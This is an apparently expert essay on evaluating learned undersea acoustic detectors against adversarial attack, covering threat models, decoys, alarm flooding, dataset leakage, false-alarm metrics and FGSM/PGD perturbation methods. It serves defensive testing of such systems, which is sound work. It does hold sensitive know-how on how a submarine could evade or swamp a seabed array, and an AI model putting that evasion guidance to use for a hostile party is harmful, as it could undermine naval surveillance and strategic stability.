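Suppose forty hydrophones lie on the seabed in a strait, and a cable carries their data to shore. An autoencoder scores two-second spectrograms from each beam, and its threshold allows about four false alarms a day. The opponent is a conventional submarine whose crew wants to pass at 4 knots on electric drive.

| Part | Assumption for the main test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
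| Goal | Hide for the whole passage | One alarm may be enough to bring an aircraft |
| Point of entry | The water, through a sound source on the submarine | Needs no break-in; data link and training data get their own tests |
| Knowledge | Type of detector and the opponent's own recordings of the strait; no weights, threshold or sight of alarms | A navy could gather this much without a spy |
| Budget | Added sound at least 10 dB below the submarine's own noise in every frequency band, measured one metre from the hull | Costs at most 5% in range against an energy detector |
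| Success | The distance at which the array catches half of all passages shrinks by a quarter or more | Worth as much as making the vessel 2.5 dB quieter |

The analyst should repeat the test with a sound crafted using full knowledge of the model, to find the worst case, and again with random noise of the same power in place of the crafted sound. If the random noise works just as well, the result is little evidence of a specific weakness to crafted perturbations. The analyst should test separately for the effect of distortion on the way to the hydrophones.

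The opponent in the first row must hide a whole passage, which is much harder than hiding a single clip. With the source and noise levels that Weinberg and van der Merwe assume and an ideal array gain of 16 dB, an energy detector would detect this submarine at about 3 km. A submarine that passes straight over the array would then be in range for about 49 minutes, or nearly 1,500 clips. If failures are independent and the perturbation hides 99% of the clips that would otherwise set off an alarm, up to 15 clips still set one off. But a perturbation that exploits a lasting weakness could work on nearly every clip, so the test should score complete passages rather than clips drawn at random.

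Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues recommend asking whether the opponent wants to interfere with the system at all, what it could plausibly do, what it would have to spend or give up to do it, and what the defender would have to spend or give up to counter it. Weighing the opponent's options this way often points to something simpler than a perturbation, such as slowing down. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, cites a Chinese naval study of the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 km wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific. The study estimated that a SOSUS array there could detect the broadband noise of a fast submarine at 50 to 89 km, but of a slow one at only 5 to 52 km. Slowing down could therefore help the opponent more than a perturbation that shortens the detection range by a quarter. A fair test compares the crafted signal with the best the submarine could do without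 it.

### Masking, decoys and imitation

Masking means raising the noise until it covers the vessel's sound. It works on any detector, learned or not, because it lowers the SNR. Raising the noise at the array by 6 dB halves the detection range under the usual spreading assumption. A noise source 10 km away would have to be about 20 dB louder than the submarine in the example, or roughly a hundred times as powerful, to cause that rise. An array can also reject noise that comes from a different direction than the vessel, and the anomaly detector may well flag the noise source itself.

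An opponent can get the same benefit simply by waiting for louder background noise. Stefanick reports that noise in the deep centre of the South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 (20 dB) between winter and summer, which is enough on its own to cut a detection range to a tenth. Passing merchant ships give shorter periods of cover. A test that uses only quiet recordings will therefore miss the conditions a patient opponent would choose.

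Decoys can also be low-tech. According to Stefanick, an opponent could record a real submarine and loop the recording through an underwater loudspeaker. Shallow water makes the decoy harder to recognize because it strips high frequencies from distant sounds, removing some of the detail that would expose it. Russia's Rubin design bureau has advertised an underwater drone called Surrogat, with a range of about 1,400 km, which it says can imitate a submarine and lay a false trail. The drone's actual condition and reliability are unknown. Stefanick expects AI-generated sound to improve such decoys but not transform them, because plain recordings already work.

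Imitating whales or dolphins is mainly a way to communicate covertly. The sender lets an eavesdropper hear the signal and hopes it will pass for an animal, rather than making it too weak to detect. The US Navy tested coded messages based on whale sounds in the early 1970s under the name Project COMBO. In 2013 Songzuo Liu, Gang Qiao and Asim Ismail published a method that uses dolphin sounds and encodes messages in the time between clicks. A good imitation gets a low anomaly score because the normal recordings include real animals. Imitation is less useful to a submarine trying to hide, because the submarine still makes machinery noise.

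A listener can look for several signs of an imitation. Whales come up to breathe, move about and keep to certain seasons, so a "whale" that calls for days from one spot on the seabed deserves a closer look. The timing of clicks may also follow a code too neatly. The easiest sign to calculate is repetition, which gives away looped decoys as well. The listener compares a stretch of recording with another stretch one loop later. If the same sound is present in both, the match exceeds what chance would produce by

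d = √n × r / (1 + r)

standard deviations, where n is the number of independent samples in each stretch and r is now the SNR as a plain ratio. For a loop of 100 seconds in a band 100 Hz wide, n is 20,000. At an SNR of −10 dB, d is almost 13. The listener doesn't know the length of the loop and may have to try several hundred thousand possibilities, but chance alone would rarely push any of them above 6. The formula assumes that the sound path stays the same from one loop to the next. It also applies only to irregular sound, since steady machinery tones match themselves at many delays. And an opponent who varies the recording escapes the test altogether.

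Research on speech suggests how hard such checks are in practice. In the ASVspoof 2017 challenge, teams had to tell live voices from replayed recordings. The organisers compared systems at the setting where the share of recordings wrongly accepted equals the share of live voices wrongly rejected. Their own baseline had an error rate of about 25%, and only 20 of 49 teams did better. The best entry reached about 7%. If a check on whale calls performed that well and an array heard 10,000 real calls a day, it would wrongly flag about 700 of them, so it would be more useful as one clue among several than as an alarm of its own.

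### The RAND study of hiding from military AI

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues asked how much of the academic work on adversarial examples would matter in a real conflict. They finished the research in August 2021 and published it in 2022. In their scenario, one side tries to hide a valuable object and the other uses AI to search for it in aerial photographs, radar images and intercepted speech, but none of the experiments used sonar.

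The image test measured how much an attacker gains from knowing about the target. The researchers trained a simple classifier on CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten classes, and attacked it with the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues. When the attacker had no access to the model itself, it built a substitute and relied on transfer, in which a perturbation built on one model also works against another.

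| What the attacker had | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| The complete model | 8% |
| The training data and the design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so even the attacker who knew nothing did almost as much damage as possible. When this attacker also trained its substitute on blurred images, to mimic a different sensor, accuracy was only 20%. The researchers conclude that defenders should protect their models and training data, but secrecy preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy in this experiment. They suspect that the photographs were so uniform that the attacker's substitute closely resembled the original. They don't report the size of the perturbation. A large enough change will ruin any classifier, so the figures are hard to apply to a detector with a stated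 perturbation limit.

The attacks did much worse outdoors. The researchers printed colourful patterns designed to confuse object detectors, put them on a Jeep, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. Adding the patterns digitally had cut detection to nearly zero in all three models they tested. The printed versions confused the models at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers note that even a pattern that worked on 99% of video frames would leave the vehicle detectable once every 3.3 seconds. This calculation assumes that each failure is independent, as does the one for the submarine's passage.

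For radar, the researchers simulated metal reflectors, which appear as bright spots in the image. A reflector in the middle of each vehicle lowered the model's detection score from 57% to 32%, while reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the model on images with reflectors brought its score back to 56%. They consider the tactic poor anyway, because a bright spot attracts attention.

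The speech test is the closest to sonar. A model that identified speakers from recordings in Mandarin was right 82% of the time. A crafted perturbation too faint to hear cut this to 70%. Turning down the volume cut it to 75%, adding static to 56%, and lowering the sampling rate to 32%, even though a 10% reduction in the rate was inaudible. The comparison with these cruder methods is lopsided because the researchers had built the crafted perturbation against a different model, one that turns speech into text, and it succeeded every time against that kind of model. The 70% therefore shows how well the perturbation carried over to another task. An attack aimed at the speaker model might have reduced accuracy much more.

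A second result from the speech test matters more for anomaly detection. In a plot of the main differences between the recordings, those with static, low volume or slow sampling stood apart from normal speech, while the crafted ones were much harder to separate from it. Static that defeats a speaker model could therefore raise an alarm in an anomaly detector, so the ranking of methods might be reversed at sea.

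The study concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. Its reasons are that these attacks require a lot of knowledge and are hard to carry out physically, and that older tricks are often cheaper and work better. The evidence is strongest for the physical difficulty, because the researchers saw an attack that had worked digitally fail outdoors. The evidence on knowledge points the other way, because the attacker who lacked that knowledge did well in the image test.

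The conclusion is also narrow. The researchers left decoys and false alarms for later work, although these are probably the easiest ways to disturb an anomaly detector. They tested only a few models and could not reproduce some published attacks, which they suspect were hand-picked successes. They were more worried about audio attacks. Their own crafted recordings failed after a radio transmission, but static made the unaltered ones fail too. Another group's attack, FAKEBOB, needed only a speaker-recognition model's outputs and succeeded 70 to 100% of the time when a loudspeaker played it into a microphone. Most such tests placed the loudspeaker and microphone side by side in a quiet room. Still, the researchers warned more than five years ago that audio attacks could be approaching operational relevance.

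Some naval writers want to use such attacks themselves. A May 2022 U.S. Naval Institute article argues that submarines and underwater drones should emit deceptive sounds near hostile sensors, because quietness alone may not work against an equal opponent. It cites an experiment in which small changes to songs made a speech system recognize the words "open the door", but it offers no test on sonar. Neither this article nor the RAND study settles whether a crafted sound can hide a submarine, so an analyst would be wise to test for it without assuming that it works.

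### What each error costs

A missed detection can be expensive because of the search that follows. Stefanick gives an example with missile submarines, which carry nuclear weapons and rely on staying hidden. Two attack submarines look for one missile submarine in an area of 600,000 square kilometres. Each moves at 10 km per hour and detects anything within 10 km on either side. Because the target keeps moving, the chance of having found it after time t is

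P(t) = 1 − exp(−C t / A)

where A is the area and C is the area that both searchers cover per hour, here 400 square kilometres. It takes about 180 days to reach 95%. If an array near the port had caught the submarine on its way out, an attack submarine could have followed it from there and skipped the search.

False alarms lengthen the search. If the searchers meet one false contact in every ten hours of searching and spend five hours checking it, the 180-day search takes 270 days. False contacts can also cause the software that joins detections into tracks to link unrelated detections into the path of a vessel that doesn't exist. Stefanick notes that above a certain density of false alarms, some tracking methods fail even with unlimited computing power.

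Flooding the array with false alarms can also hide an intruder. Suppose catching an intruder is worth a thousand times the cost of checking an alarm, so checking is worthwhile as long as more than 0.1% of alarms are real. If one intruder passes each month, the array catches it half the time, and there are four false alarms a day, about 0.4% of alarms are real and each is worth checking. If the opponent's decoys add forty alarms a day, the share of real ones drops below 0.04%, and a commander weighing costs will stop sending aircraft. The submarine then gets through even though its sound and the detector's score for it are unchanged.

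Flooding alerts the defender to interference, and Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues point out that every decoy gives the defender an example for retraining. A successful hiding attack may go unnoticed for years, which probably makes hiding more valuable to the opponent in peacetime. But in a crisis that lasts a few days, an opponent may not care whether the defender notices the flood.

### Will better sensing expose missile submarines?

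The consequences are most serious for missile submarines, because a country that can hide them can strike back after a nuclear attack. Exposing them could be dangerous for both sides. Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) argues that if foreign navies can track China's missile submarines with conventional forces, China may feel pressure to reconsider its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Researchers disagree on whether AI and new sensors will make the oceans "transparent" enough for this to happen.

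A group at the Australian National University concluded that the oceans are likely to become transparent by the 2050s, where "likely" means a probability of 75%. *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (Williams, 2020) describes how the group split the question into smaller ones, rated the evidence for each, and combined the ratings. Williams acknowledges that the choice of questions and evidence was subjective, so the number summarises expert judgement and is not a measurement. David Stupples, an electronic warfare researcher in London, suggested in 2025 that it could happen by the 2030s. He expects AI to combine data from drone swarms, satellites, magnetic sensors and seabed internet cables, which can pick up vibrations. He concedes that this remains technically ambitious and that decoy drones could confuse the detectors.

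Stefanick disagrees, mainly because of how many underwater drones it would take to follow US missile submarines across 10 million square kilometres of ocean. The drones would have to hand over to each other. If they can signal over 10 km, which is generous, the task needs about 100,000 of them on station at all times, plus more in transit and repair. No existing satellite sensor can reliably find deep, slow submarines either. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) also finds that the laws of physics, "for now", keep the seas far from transparent. Bruce Jones, who co-wrote it, told Newsweek that physics limits how far, how fast and how much anyone can communicate with an underwater drone (O'Connor, 2026, *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*). Swarms like those Stupples describes depend on such communication.

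Warming seas may help submarines as well. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) simulated how sound would travel in six areas in 2070–2099 compared with 1970–1999. Submarines became significantly harder to hear in the middle latitudes of the North Atlantic and moderately harder to hear in three other areas. Detection did not change significantly in the South China Sea, where some of China's missile submarines are thought to patrol. The future period simulated also begins well after the 2050s, so the study can't refute either forecast.

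The sceptics have the better case for the next two decades. Their estimates rest on ranges and areas that others can check, while forecasts of a transparent ocean depend on sensors that nobody has shown to work across an ocean. The sceptics' case is weaker close to shore. Stefanick expects learned detectors to help most where fixed sensors record the same waters continuously, because they can learn the local background well, and this favours a country guarding its own coast. A seabed array in a strait is one such detector, and an opponent who can't avoid the strait has the strongest reason to try to fool it.

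## Building a baseline whose numbers can be trusted

An attack test measures how far a detector's performance falls, so the analyst first needs a baseline measurement on unaltered sound. Published baselines for ship noise are often much too high. Suppose a model scores 99% on clean recordings and 60% on perturbed ones, but would score only 64% on clean recordings of ships absent from its training data. Most of the fall may then come from the perturbation disrupting details memorised from the training recordings, which would not have helped the model at sea. An inflated baseline can also hide a weakness. A model that identifies recordings by the hum of the recording equipment may keep its score under attack because the perturbation doesn't change the hum.

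### What the public recordings contain

Researchers outside navies depend on a few public collections. ShipsEar, long the usual choice, holds 90 recordings from the coast of north-west Spain. *Modulation Feature Enhancement with a Multi-Stage Attention Network* (2026) cuts them into five-second clips and gets 832 clips of passenger ships but only 40 of tugs and 26 of pilot boats. DeepShip is larger, with 265 vessels, but covers just four types. *Introducing the Brand New QiandaoEar22 Dataset for Specific Ship Identification* (2024) adds recordings from a Chinese lake, all made within five days. The two largest collections are from 2026. *UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues) presents recordings of 4,218 vessels, and *ONCship* covers 22 vessel types at six stations.

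| Dataset | Place and period | Total hours | Hours without ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShipsEar | North-west Spain, 2012–13 | 3 | 0.3 |
| DeepShip | Strait of Georgia, Canada, 2016–18 | 47 | 0 |
| QiandaoEar22 | Qiandao Lake, China, 2022 | 31 | 22 |
| UniqueShip | Strait of Georgia, Canada, 2016–23 | 3,437 | 977 |
| ONCship | British Columbia, Canada, 2016–26 | 4,521 | 7.4 |

The three Canadian collections all draw on the archive of one observatory, Ocean Networks Canada, so when a model is trained on one collection and tested on another, the same ships, or even the same passages, may appear in both.

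None of these collections contains recordings of submarines on patrol. *Underwater Target Recognition based on Multi-Decision LOFAR Spectrum Enhancement* notes that navies keep most of their databases secret. ONCship has about 11 hours labelled "Military", but the labels come from AIS, the radio system through which ships broadcast their identity and position, so they cover only vessels that were broadcasting. Sun, An and colleagues (2026) include a simulated "naval vessel" and a simulated "underwater vehicle" in *UA-Bench*. The underwater vehicle always has five or seven propeller blades and tones between 10 and 200 Hz. They acknowledge that their benchmark tests recognition of categories defined by the simulator, not of real vessels.

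The collections also lack labelled attacks, so an analyst has to create the crafted signals and cannot check them against real attacks.

### How leakage inflates a score

Data leakage means that the test data share something with the training data that the model will not have in real use. It happens easily with sound because developers cut each recording into clips of a few seconds, shuffle the clips, and set some aside for testing. The training set then often contains a neighbouring clip with the same ship, distance, weather and electrical hum as a test clip. Even when developers put each whole recording in only one set, the same ship may appear in both sets because it passed the hydrophone twice.

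Hashemi and colleagues measured the effect by training the same type of network on random splits and on splits that kept each vessel's clips in one set and each day's background noise in one set. They repeated each comparison on five different splits. VTUAD is a smaller collection from the same Canadian archive.

| Dataset | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, vessels and background days kept apart |
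|---|---|---|
| DeepShip | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| VTUAD | 88.8% | 41.6% |
| UniqueShip | 82.6% | 66.5% |

The differences between datasets are partly due to how the researchers made the random splits. For DeepShip they shuffled whole files, so the training and test sets could contain the same ship but not the same moment. For VTUAD they shuffled one-second clips, so neighbouring seconds of one passage could end up in both sets. The version of VTUAD they tested also has only five tankers, which leaves about four for training when no vessel can appear in both sets. Some of VTUAD's 47-point drop is probably due to this shortage rather than leakage.

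Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, doubted their own result after their small network reached 99.1% accuracy on a ready-made version of ShipsEar with 1,778 training clips and 445 test clips. The clips could not be traced to their original recordings, so the researchers could not rule out leakage between the training and test sets. For contrast, they cite *Boosting-Inspired sequential multi-head learning for underwater acoustic target recognition* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which kept ShipsEar training and test recordings separate and reported 63.96% accuracy for ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network.

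The 35-point gap can't be attributed to leakage alone. The models and audio preparation differed, and Soti and colleagues used the test clips to choose some settings, which itself inflates a score. Scores can also vary when training and test recordings are kept separate. *Advancing Robust Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition through Multi-task Learning and Multi-Gate Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) also kept them separate and reports 83.62% for the same type of network on ShipsEar. It used longer clips and nine classes, four of which had only one recording each in the test set, so the result for each of those four could depend on one boat on one day.

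Soti and colleagues also tried to reproduce a published accuracy of 95.13% on DeepShip. Their version reached 99.47% on the training recordings but only 62.13% on recordings it had not seen. The original publication left out some details of its method, so they could not determine why their result differed. The wide gap between training and test scores shows that their network had memorised much of its training data.

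Background noise can leak too, even with a careful split. Panteli and colleagues kept training and test recordings separate, and their classifier correctly identified 77.1% of noisy clips but only 71.3% after they removed noise. They suspect that it had learned background sounds that happened to accompany certain ship types. The noise removal may also have deleted faint ship sounds, and their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

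### Meeting an unknown ship

Open-set re-identification is the nearest public test of how a system handles a vessel that is new to it. The system compares a new passage with stored passages and either identifies the individual vessel or returns "unknown". Tyagi (2026), in *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise*, trained a network on 646 vessels and tested it on others, recorded off Brazil. For each of 96 passages, the network ranked 98 stored passages by similarity. It ranked the right vessel first 25% of the time, against 26% for a conventional method that compares machinery tones. The network's AUROC was 82%, which here is the chance that it scores two passages of one vessel as more similar than passages of two different vessels.

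These scores would have looked much better without a check for duplicates. The Brazilian archive sometimes files one passage under several numbers. Tyagi compared the audio itself and found that 115 test recordings came from only 99 separate passages. With the duplicates left in, the network appeared to find the right vessel 41% of the time, and the tone method 47% of the time.

The network also used recording equipment as a shortcut. When Tyagi compared ShipsEar recordings with a mixture of Spanish and Brazilian ones, the AUROC was 86%, but it fell to 56% when all the candidates were Spanish, so the network had largely been recognising the place. On a Canadian hydrophone that was new to the system, the AUROC for seven unfamiliar vessels was 53%, barely better than guessing, and extra training on 90 other vessels from that hydrophone raised it only to 55%. Seven vessels are too few for a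 precise estimate, but the result doesn't support the idea that a detector trained in one strait will work in another.

Labeling a vessel "unknown" requires a similarity threshold. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the network wrongly matches 26% of pairs of different vessels and misses 26% of true pairs. But the network compares each intruder with about a hundred stored passages. If those comparisons were independent, almost every intruder would match at least one passage and pass as a known ship. To keep that risk to 1%, no more than about one comparison in 10,000 could produce a false match. Real comparisons are related, so the risk grows more slowly, but it still grows with every stored passage. Tyagi did not set a threshold to meet a limit on false alarms, and recommends the system only for giving analysts a shortlist.

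### Splitting the data and setting the threshold

For the array in the strait, a sound procedure starts by splitting the data as Hashemi and colleagues did, with each vessel in only one set and background noise grouped by day. They point out that two ships recorded on the same day can still share its weather and noise, so it is safer to keep each day's ship recordings in one set too. Hummel and colleagues also separated past from future. They trained on DeepShip recordings up to November 2017 and tested on later ones, in which almost 60% of the clips came from ships new to the model. This is close to how a navy would use a detector. The analyst should extend the test over a full year and report results for each season. A test at a second site matters if the navy plans to use the detector elsewhere.

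The vessel rule needs one exception for anomaly detectors, because they are supposed to learn ships that pass regularly, such as a ferry. These ships may appear in both training and testing as long as the passages come from different days. Results for regular ships and new merchant ships should be reported separately, since the new ones will probably cause more false alarms.

Testers can leave out one vessel class at a time from training and use it to stand in for intruders, but they need to check for overlapping labels. ONCship lists "Tug" and "Towing" as separate types, and a tug pulling a barge could carry either label, so removing only one would leave very similar sounds in the training set. Panteli and colleagues describe their anomaly detector's training data as 99% background and 1% "contamination". They used tugs as the contamination, so the detector may have been trained on some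 tug sounds before it was tested on tugs.

The normal recordings kept aside for setting the threshold must be long enough to support the claimed false-alarm rate. If a detector raises no alarms over some period, its true rate could still be as high as about three per period (at 95% confidence). ONCship's 7.4 hours without ships therefore cannot show that a detector raises fewer than about ten false alarms a day. Three full days without an alarm would support a claim of at most one a day, provided that alarms occur independently. But a single storm can cause dozens, so the recordings need to cover many separate days.

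"Normal" recordings may contain ships. Hashemi and colleagues counted sound as background when no ship was broadcasting within 8 km, but had to discard background stretches longer than 22 hours after finding that they contained many ships. *Sea-Scan* (Tian, Raj and colleagues, 2026) monitored vibrations along a 120 km fibre-optic cable between Wales and Dublin. Its system flagged 42 of 4,343 supposedly empty half-hour windows (about 1%), and manual review found tones in them that resembled ship noise.

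Even a small share of ship recordings in the normal data can ruin a strict threshold. Suppose 1% of the normal recordings contain ships and the detector scores them all above the empty sea. A threshold at the 99.99th percentile would then fall among the ship scores, and the detector would miss 99% of similar ships. Before fixing the threshold, the analyst should examine the highest-scoring normal windows and remove those with clear signs of a vessel, such as machinery lines. Removing every odd sound would push the threshold too low and cause false alarms later.

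The last step before any attack is to measure how much scores vary naturally. The analyst can follow one ferry over many days, compare neighbouring hydrophones, and add recorded rain to a clip or change its volume slightly. Hashemi and colleagues used facts about a ship, such as its length and speed, to predict whether their classifier would name it correctly. These predictions were right in 77% of cases, against 62% for always guessing "correct". Distance alone hardly improved the predictions within their 2 km limit. Speed matters especially because slowing down is an intruder's simplest way to become quieter. Tyagi could not test its effect for lack of recordings of the same vessels at a range of known speeds. UniqueShip might supply some, as it includes speeds and has 1,140 hours of recordings from only 297 tugs.

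These measurements give the attack something to beat, such as the effect of slowing down by two knots.

### Counting false alarms by the day

Accuracy is a poor measure when anomalies are rare. Tugs made up 1% of the test described by Panteli and colleagues, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate, compared with the 91% they reported.

AUROC avoids that problem, but it averages over all possible thresholds, including many that would produce thousands of alarms a day. A detector that scores five-second windows makes 17,280 decisions a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 173 false alarms a day per hydrophone. If one intruder a month stays in range for ten minutes, it fills 120 windows. A detector that flags half of them produces 60 true alarms and nearly 5,200 false ones that month.

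The effect on an attack test is easy to calculate if normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves of equal width. If d is the gap between their averages in standard deviations, and z is the threshold measured from the normal average, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)  and  detection rate = Φ(d − z)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A 1% false-alarm rate puts z at 2.33, and one false alarm a day puts it at about 3.86. In the last row of the table, an attack lowers every anomalous score by one standard deviation.

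| Detector | d | AUROC | Windows detected at 173 false alarms a day | Windows detected at one false alarm a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, clean | 2.33 | 95% | 50% | 6% |
| Strong, clean | 4.36 | 99.9% | 98% | 69% |
| Strong, attacked | 3.36 | 99.1% | 85% | 31% |

The attack lowers the strong detector's AUROC by less than one point but eliminates more than half of its detections at one false alarm a day. An analyst who looked only at AUROC would probably call the detector robust.

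A false-alarm percentage also means little without the window length. Tian and colleagues report that their system detected 97.8% of ship crossings and gave false alarms in 1.98% of empty windows. With half-hour windows, that is about one false alarm a day for each 5 km section, or some 20 a day along the 108 km of cable at sea. With five-second windows, the same percentage would give 342 a day for a single hydrophone. The reported percentage may overstate the true rate, because the empty windows in the test came from the same collection as the 42 suspected ships.

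The figure to report is the detection rate at a fixed number of false alarms per hydrophone per day, measured on clean and attacked recordings with the same threshold. One false alarm a day is a reasonable starting point, though a navy with more operators might accept more. Consecutive alarms from one cause should count as one event because an operator would respond to them together, and the rule for grouping them should be fixed in advance.

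Detection figures should also cover whole vessel passages, not only individual windows, because a vessel that is too quiet to detect in one window is usually too quiet in the next.

The number of different vessels also limits the precision of the result. Thousands of clips from thirty vessels are closer to thirty independent trials than to thousands. If a detector catches 70% of thirty vessels, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way. Testing the detector on clean and attacked versions of the same passages narrows the uncertainty about the attack's effect, because each vessel is compared with itself. More vessels help more than longer recordings. In tests by Hashemi and colleagues, doubling the number of vessels in the training data raised accuracy by about 2.5 points, while doubling the hours raised it by about one point.

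## Attacking the detector on recorded data

Once the baseline is reliable, the analyst can attack the detector using stored recordings. This test favors the attacker, who knows the model's weights and the exact recording to be changed, and the sea does not distort the added signal. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends such white-box tests because a system's design rarely stays secret, and because a model that resists a fully informed attacker also resists a less informed one.

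Most tests use one of two algorithms. Both rely on the gradient, a list with one number for each entry of the input, showing how fast the model's output changes as that entry changes. The software computes the gradient much as it does in training, but uses it to adjust the input and keeps the weights fixed.

### The two algorithms

A classifier gives each class a probability, and its loss measures how wrong it is. The usual loss is

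L = −log p

where p is the probability it gives to the correct class. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 if p is 90% and 2.3 if p is 10%. An attacker tries to raise it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, computes the gradient of the loss once and changes every entry by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇L(x))

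This is the best possible attack if the loss is linear, because the gradient is then the same everywhere. On a curved loss, the best direction changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps:

1. Add a random change within the budget to the input.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point.
3. Move every entry by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
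4. If an entry is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to that limit (the "projection").
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of iterations and keep the most damaging version.

To attack an anomaly detector, the analyst replaces the loss with the anomaly score s. Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, write both directions as one rule, which is to maximise

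y × s(x)

where y is −1 for an anomaly and +1 for a normal input. PGD then lowers the scores of anomalies, causing missed detections, and raises those of normal inputs, causing false alarms. The rule works for any score that has a gradient, whereas earlier attacks, such as that of Lo and colleagues, were written for autoencoders. Cao and colleagues tried it on five image detectors that looked for defects in photographs of toothbrushes. Their AUROCs ranged from 85% to 100% on clean images. When each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of its range, all five fell to 0%, so every defective toothbrush scored lower than every good one.

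An undersea test should run attacks that lower the scores of anomalies separately from attacks that raise the scores of normal sounds, because an intruder controls only its own sound. If the threshold stays the same, raising normal scores by one standard deviation takes the earlier bell-curve detector from one false alarm a day to about 37.

Lowering a score can be harder than raising it. Suppose an autoencoder's output differs from the input by 0.02 at some entry, and the budget is 0.06. If the output stays fixed, a full FGSM step overshoots and leaves a difference of 0.04 on the other side, which makes the squared error four times larger. PGD with steps of 0.005 can stop at zero. FGSM may therefore make a detector look resistant to hiding when the attack has only overshot. In practice, the output changes with the input, so the software has to compute the gradient through the whole autoencoder.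 In a detector that measures the distance to stored recordings, the gradient points towards or away from the current nearest neighbour. The analyst should also try aiming at several other stored recordings, since a more distant one may be easier to reach.

### Choosing the settings

The budget should follow from the threat model. *T-ADD* (2025), a study of attacks on networks that estimate where a sound comes from, sizes the perturbation by its power relative to the clean signal. For a limit of R decibels below the signal, the rule is

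‖δ‖ ≤ ‖x‖ × 10^(−R/20)

where x is the signal, δ is the perturbation and the double bars mean length. PGD needs two changes to respect this limit. Each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation whenever it becomes too long.

A perturbation budget set relative to the whole recording can be too large, because a recording of a faint vessel is mostly sea noise. If the vessel's sound arrives 10 dB below the noise, a perturbation 10 dB below the whole recording is about as powerful as the vessel, which is roughly ten times the power that the threat model for the strait allows. The analyst can avoid this by mixing a known vessel sound into recorded noise and setting the budget from the vessel sound alone.

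The step size should be chosen together with the number of iterations. *A Speculative GLRT-Backed Approach for Robust Deep Learning-Based Array Processing* (2025) sets the step to the budget divided by the number of iterations. With that step, an entry that starts from its original value reaches the limit only if every step goes in the same direction, and an entry that starts at one limit can't reach the other. A common choice is a step 2.5 times as large, which lets an entry cross the whole allowed range with some steps to spare. For a budget of 0.06 and 100 iterations, this larger step is 0.0015. The analyst should then increase the number of iterations until the result stops changing. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) needed between 100 and 10,000 iterations in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

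Restarts repeat the attack from new random starting points, in case one run gets stuck. If a single run has a 20% chance of hiding a particular clip, at least one of ten independent runs succeeds 89% of the time. The analyst should count the clip as hidden if any run succeeds, because averaging over the runs would understate the worst case. For the 1,500 clips of one submarine passage, ten restarts of 100 iterations require 1.5 million gradients, or 25 minutes at 1,000 per second.

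Testing at one perturbation budget gives a success rate for that budget but little information about what a slightly stronger opponent could do. Carlini and colleagues describe a second measure, the smallest perturbation that changes the model's decision on each input. For a detector, the analyst can search for the smallest budget that brings each contact's score below the threshold and report the median of those budgets.

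The perturbation also has to be applied before the data is rescaled. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that helps to align equipment at the CERN particle accelerator. The software rescales each window of sensor readings to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before the network receives it. A change made after this step usually alters the average or standard deviation, so no real signal could have produced the result. For example, shrinking a whole spectrogram by 1%, which lowered the autoencoder's score in an earlier example, would have no effect if the detector rescaled every spectrogram this way. An attack on the rescaled data could still lower the score by shrinking it, and the test would then report a weakness that doesn't exist. Fink and colleagues avoid this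 by making the rescaling part of the model, so that the gradient passes through it back to the original signal. They also require overlapping windows to have the same perturbation wherever they share data, a rule that a test on a whole submarine passage needs too. They found errors that lasted across neighbouring windows.

### The first attacks on ship-noise classifiers

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) describe *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models* as the first study to apply such attacks to underwater target recognition. They attacked two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and DenseNet169, which pass small filters over a spectrogram and respond to local patterns. They also attacked two transformers, STM and UATRT, which cut the spectrogram into patches and compare every patch with all the others.

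The researchers cut recordings from ShipsEar and DeepShip into 5-second clips and randomly assigned 70% to training and 30% to testing. ShipsEar provided 1,007 training clips and 433 test clips in five classes, four of ships and one of background noise. DeepShip provided 7,000 training clips and 3,000 test clips in four ship classes. The networks received Mel spectrograms, whose frequency bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. Each spectrogram had 65,536 values, as many as the one in the earlier linear example. Before the attack, all four networks correctly classified more than 90% of ShipsEar clips and at least about 78% of DeepShip clips.

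The table gives the accuracy on ShipsEar, first under FGSM and then under PGD. The perturbation size is in units of the normalised spectrogram.

| Perturbation size | ResNet18 | DenseNet169 | STM | UATRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 84.5% / 83.8% | 67.9% / 53.1% | 31.6% / 23.3% | 15.9% / 8.1% |
| 0.02 | 62.4% / 53.6% | 36.3% / 12.0% | 24.9% / 21.2% | 0.5% / 0% |
| 0.03 | 38.3% / 25.4% | 20.3% / 5.1% | 22.4% / 19.9% | 0% / 0% |
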